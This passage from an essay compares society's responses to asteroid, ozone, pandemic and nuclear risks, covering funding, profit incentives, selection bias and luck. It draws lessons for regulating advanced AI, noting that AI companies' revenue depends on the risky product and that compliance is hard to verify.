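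Governments have since cut back or spent less than experts recommended, as one might expect given that voters rarely reward preparedness. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years and received pledges of about $1.5 billion at its fundraising summit in March 2022. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness required roughly $10 billion a year more in international funding, but the Pandemic Fund, created in 2022, attracted about $3 billion in pledges in its first two years. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

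No single participant was essential to producing a COVID-19 vaccine, because so many were working on one. Pfizer took no US government money for development and would probably have gone ahead without the government's advance order. Moderna had never sold a product and could hardly have paid for a large trial and new factories by itself. CEPI's early grant to Moderna was too small to be decisive, but CEPI's funding mattered more to Oxford's vaccine and to COVAX. Oxford needed AstraZeneca because universities could not have made billions of doses. Earlier public research was the hardest contribution to replace, because it had taken thirty years and no amount of spending in 2020 could have produced it in time.

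### What made these problems easier

The three cases had advantages that other catastrophic risks may lack.

| Risk | Evidence when people acted | Cost of the remedy | Can companies profit from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Craters, a comet hitting Jupiter, orbits anyone can check | About $41 million a year for NASA's search programme, plus occasional missions | Yes, as contractors |
| Ozone loss | Disputed in 1974; a measured hole by 1985 | Moderate, with substitutes available within years | Yes, once the law banned the old product |
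| COVID-19 | People were dying | Tens of billions of dollars | Yes, enormously |
| Nuclear war | Two destroyed cities and several false alarms | Giving up weapons that governments think protect them | Occasionally |
| Advanced AI | Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is | Unknown, and possibly much of the industry's expected income | From safer products, but not from stopping |

Clear evidence helped, but it didn't determine how well governments responded. Congress accepted the danger from 140-metre asteroids in 2005 but then failed to pay for the search. The first ozone treaty came before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Profit better explains who did the work. Drug companies raced one another to make vaccines, and DuPont had a financial reason to want substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Nobody could sell protection from asteroids, so the government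 had to pay for nearly everything.

### Why successes are weak evidence

These cases are well known because they went well, and choosing cases for that reason can give a badly misleading picture of which institutions work best. Suppose governments led 80 attempts and succeeded in 10 (12.5%), while nonprofits led 5 and succeeded in 2 (40%). Someone who studied only the 12 successes would conclude that governments are best at reducing risks, because they led 10 of them, even though nonprofits had the higher success rate.

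A fairer test would include failures that involved the same kinds of institutions. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments, universities, foundations and companies have worked on one ever since, but there is still no vaccine, because HIV is a far more difficult target than the COVID-19 virus. Academics have warned about climate change, governments have signed a UN treaty and spent public money on the problem, and companies have sold profitable substitutes for fossil fuels, yet emissions have kept rising. So cooperation alone can't explain the successes.

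Luck mattered too. In his Nobel lecture, Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone about a hundred times as effectively as chlorine. He thought that if the chemical industry had used bromine instead of chlorine in its products, a catastrophic ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists knew what was happening.

Nuclear war differs from all three cases because the people who would have to give up the weapons believe they need them. No one has an interest in letting an asteroid hit Earth, and no government thought its survival depended on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The trade restrictions that persuaded countries to join the ozone treaty would have much less effect on a nuclear power.

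Governments have cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, and one programme made part of that work profitable. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed that the United States buy uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons and turn it into reactor fuel. The two governments agreed, and by 2013 an American company had bought uranium from Russia equivalent to 20,000 warheads. For much of that time, the fuel supplied about a tenth of America's electricity. But the programme worked only for weapons that Russia had already decided to give up.

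An AI company's main product may be the source of danger. DuPont could lose its CFC business and keep 98% of its revenue, but a company that makes only AI models has no other business to rely on. If safeguards can remove the danger, a law requiring them might favour the companies that build them best, much as the ban on CFCs favoured companies with good substitutes. But if the only safe course is to stop building more capable models, no substitute would replace the lost income.

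Compliance would also be harder to check. Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air thousands of miles from the factories, but no instrument can detect from a distance that a company is training a dangerous model.
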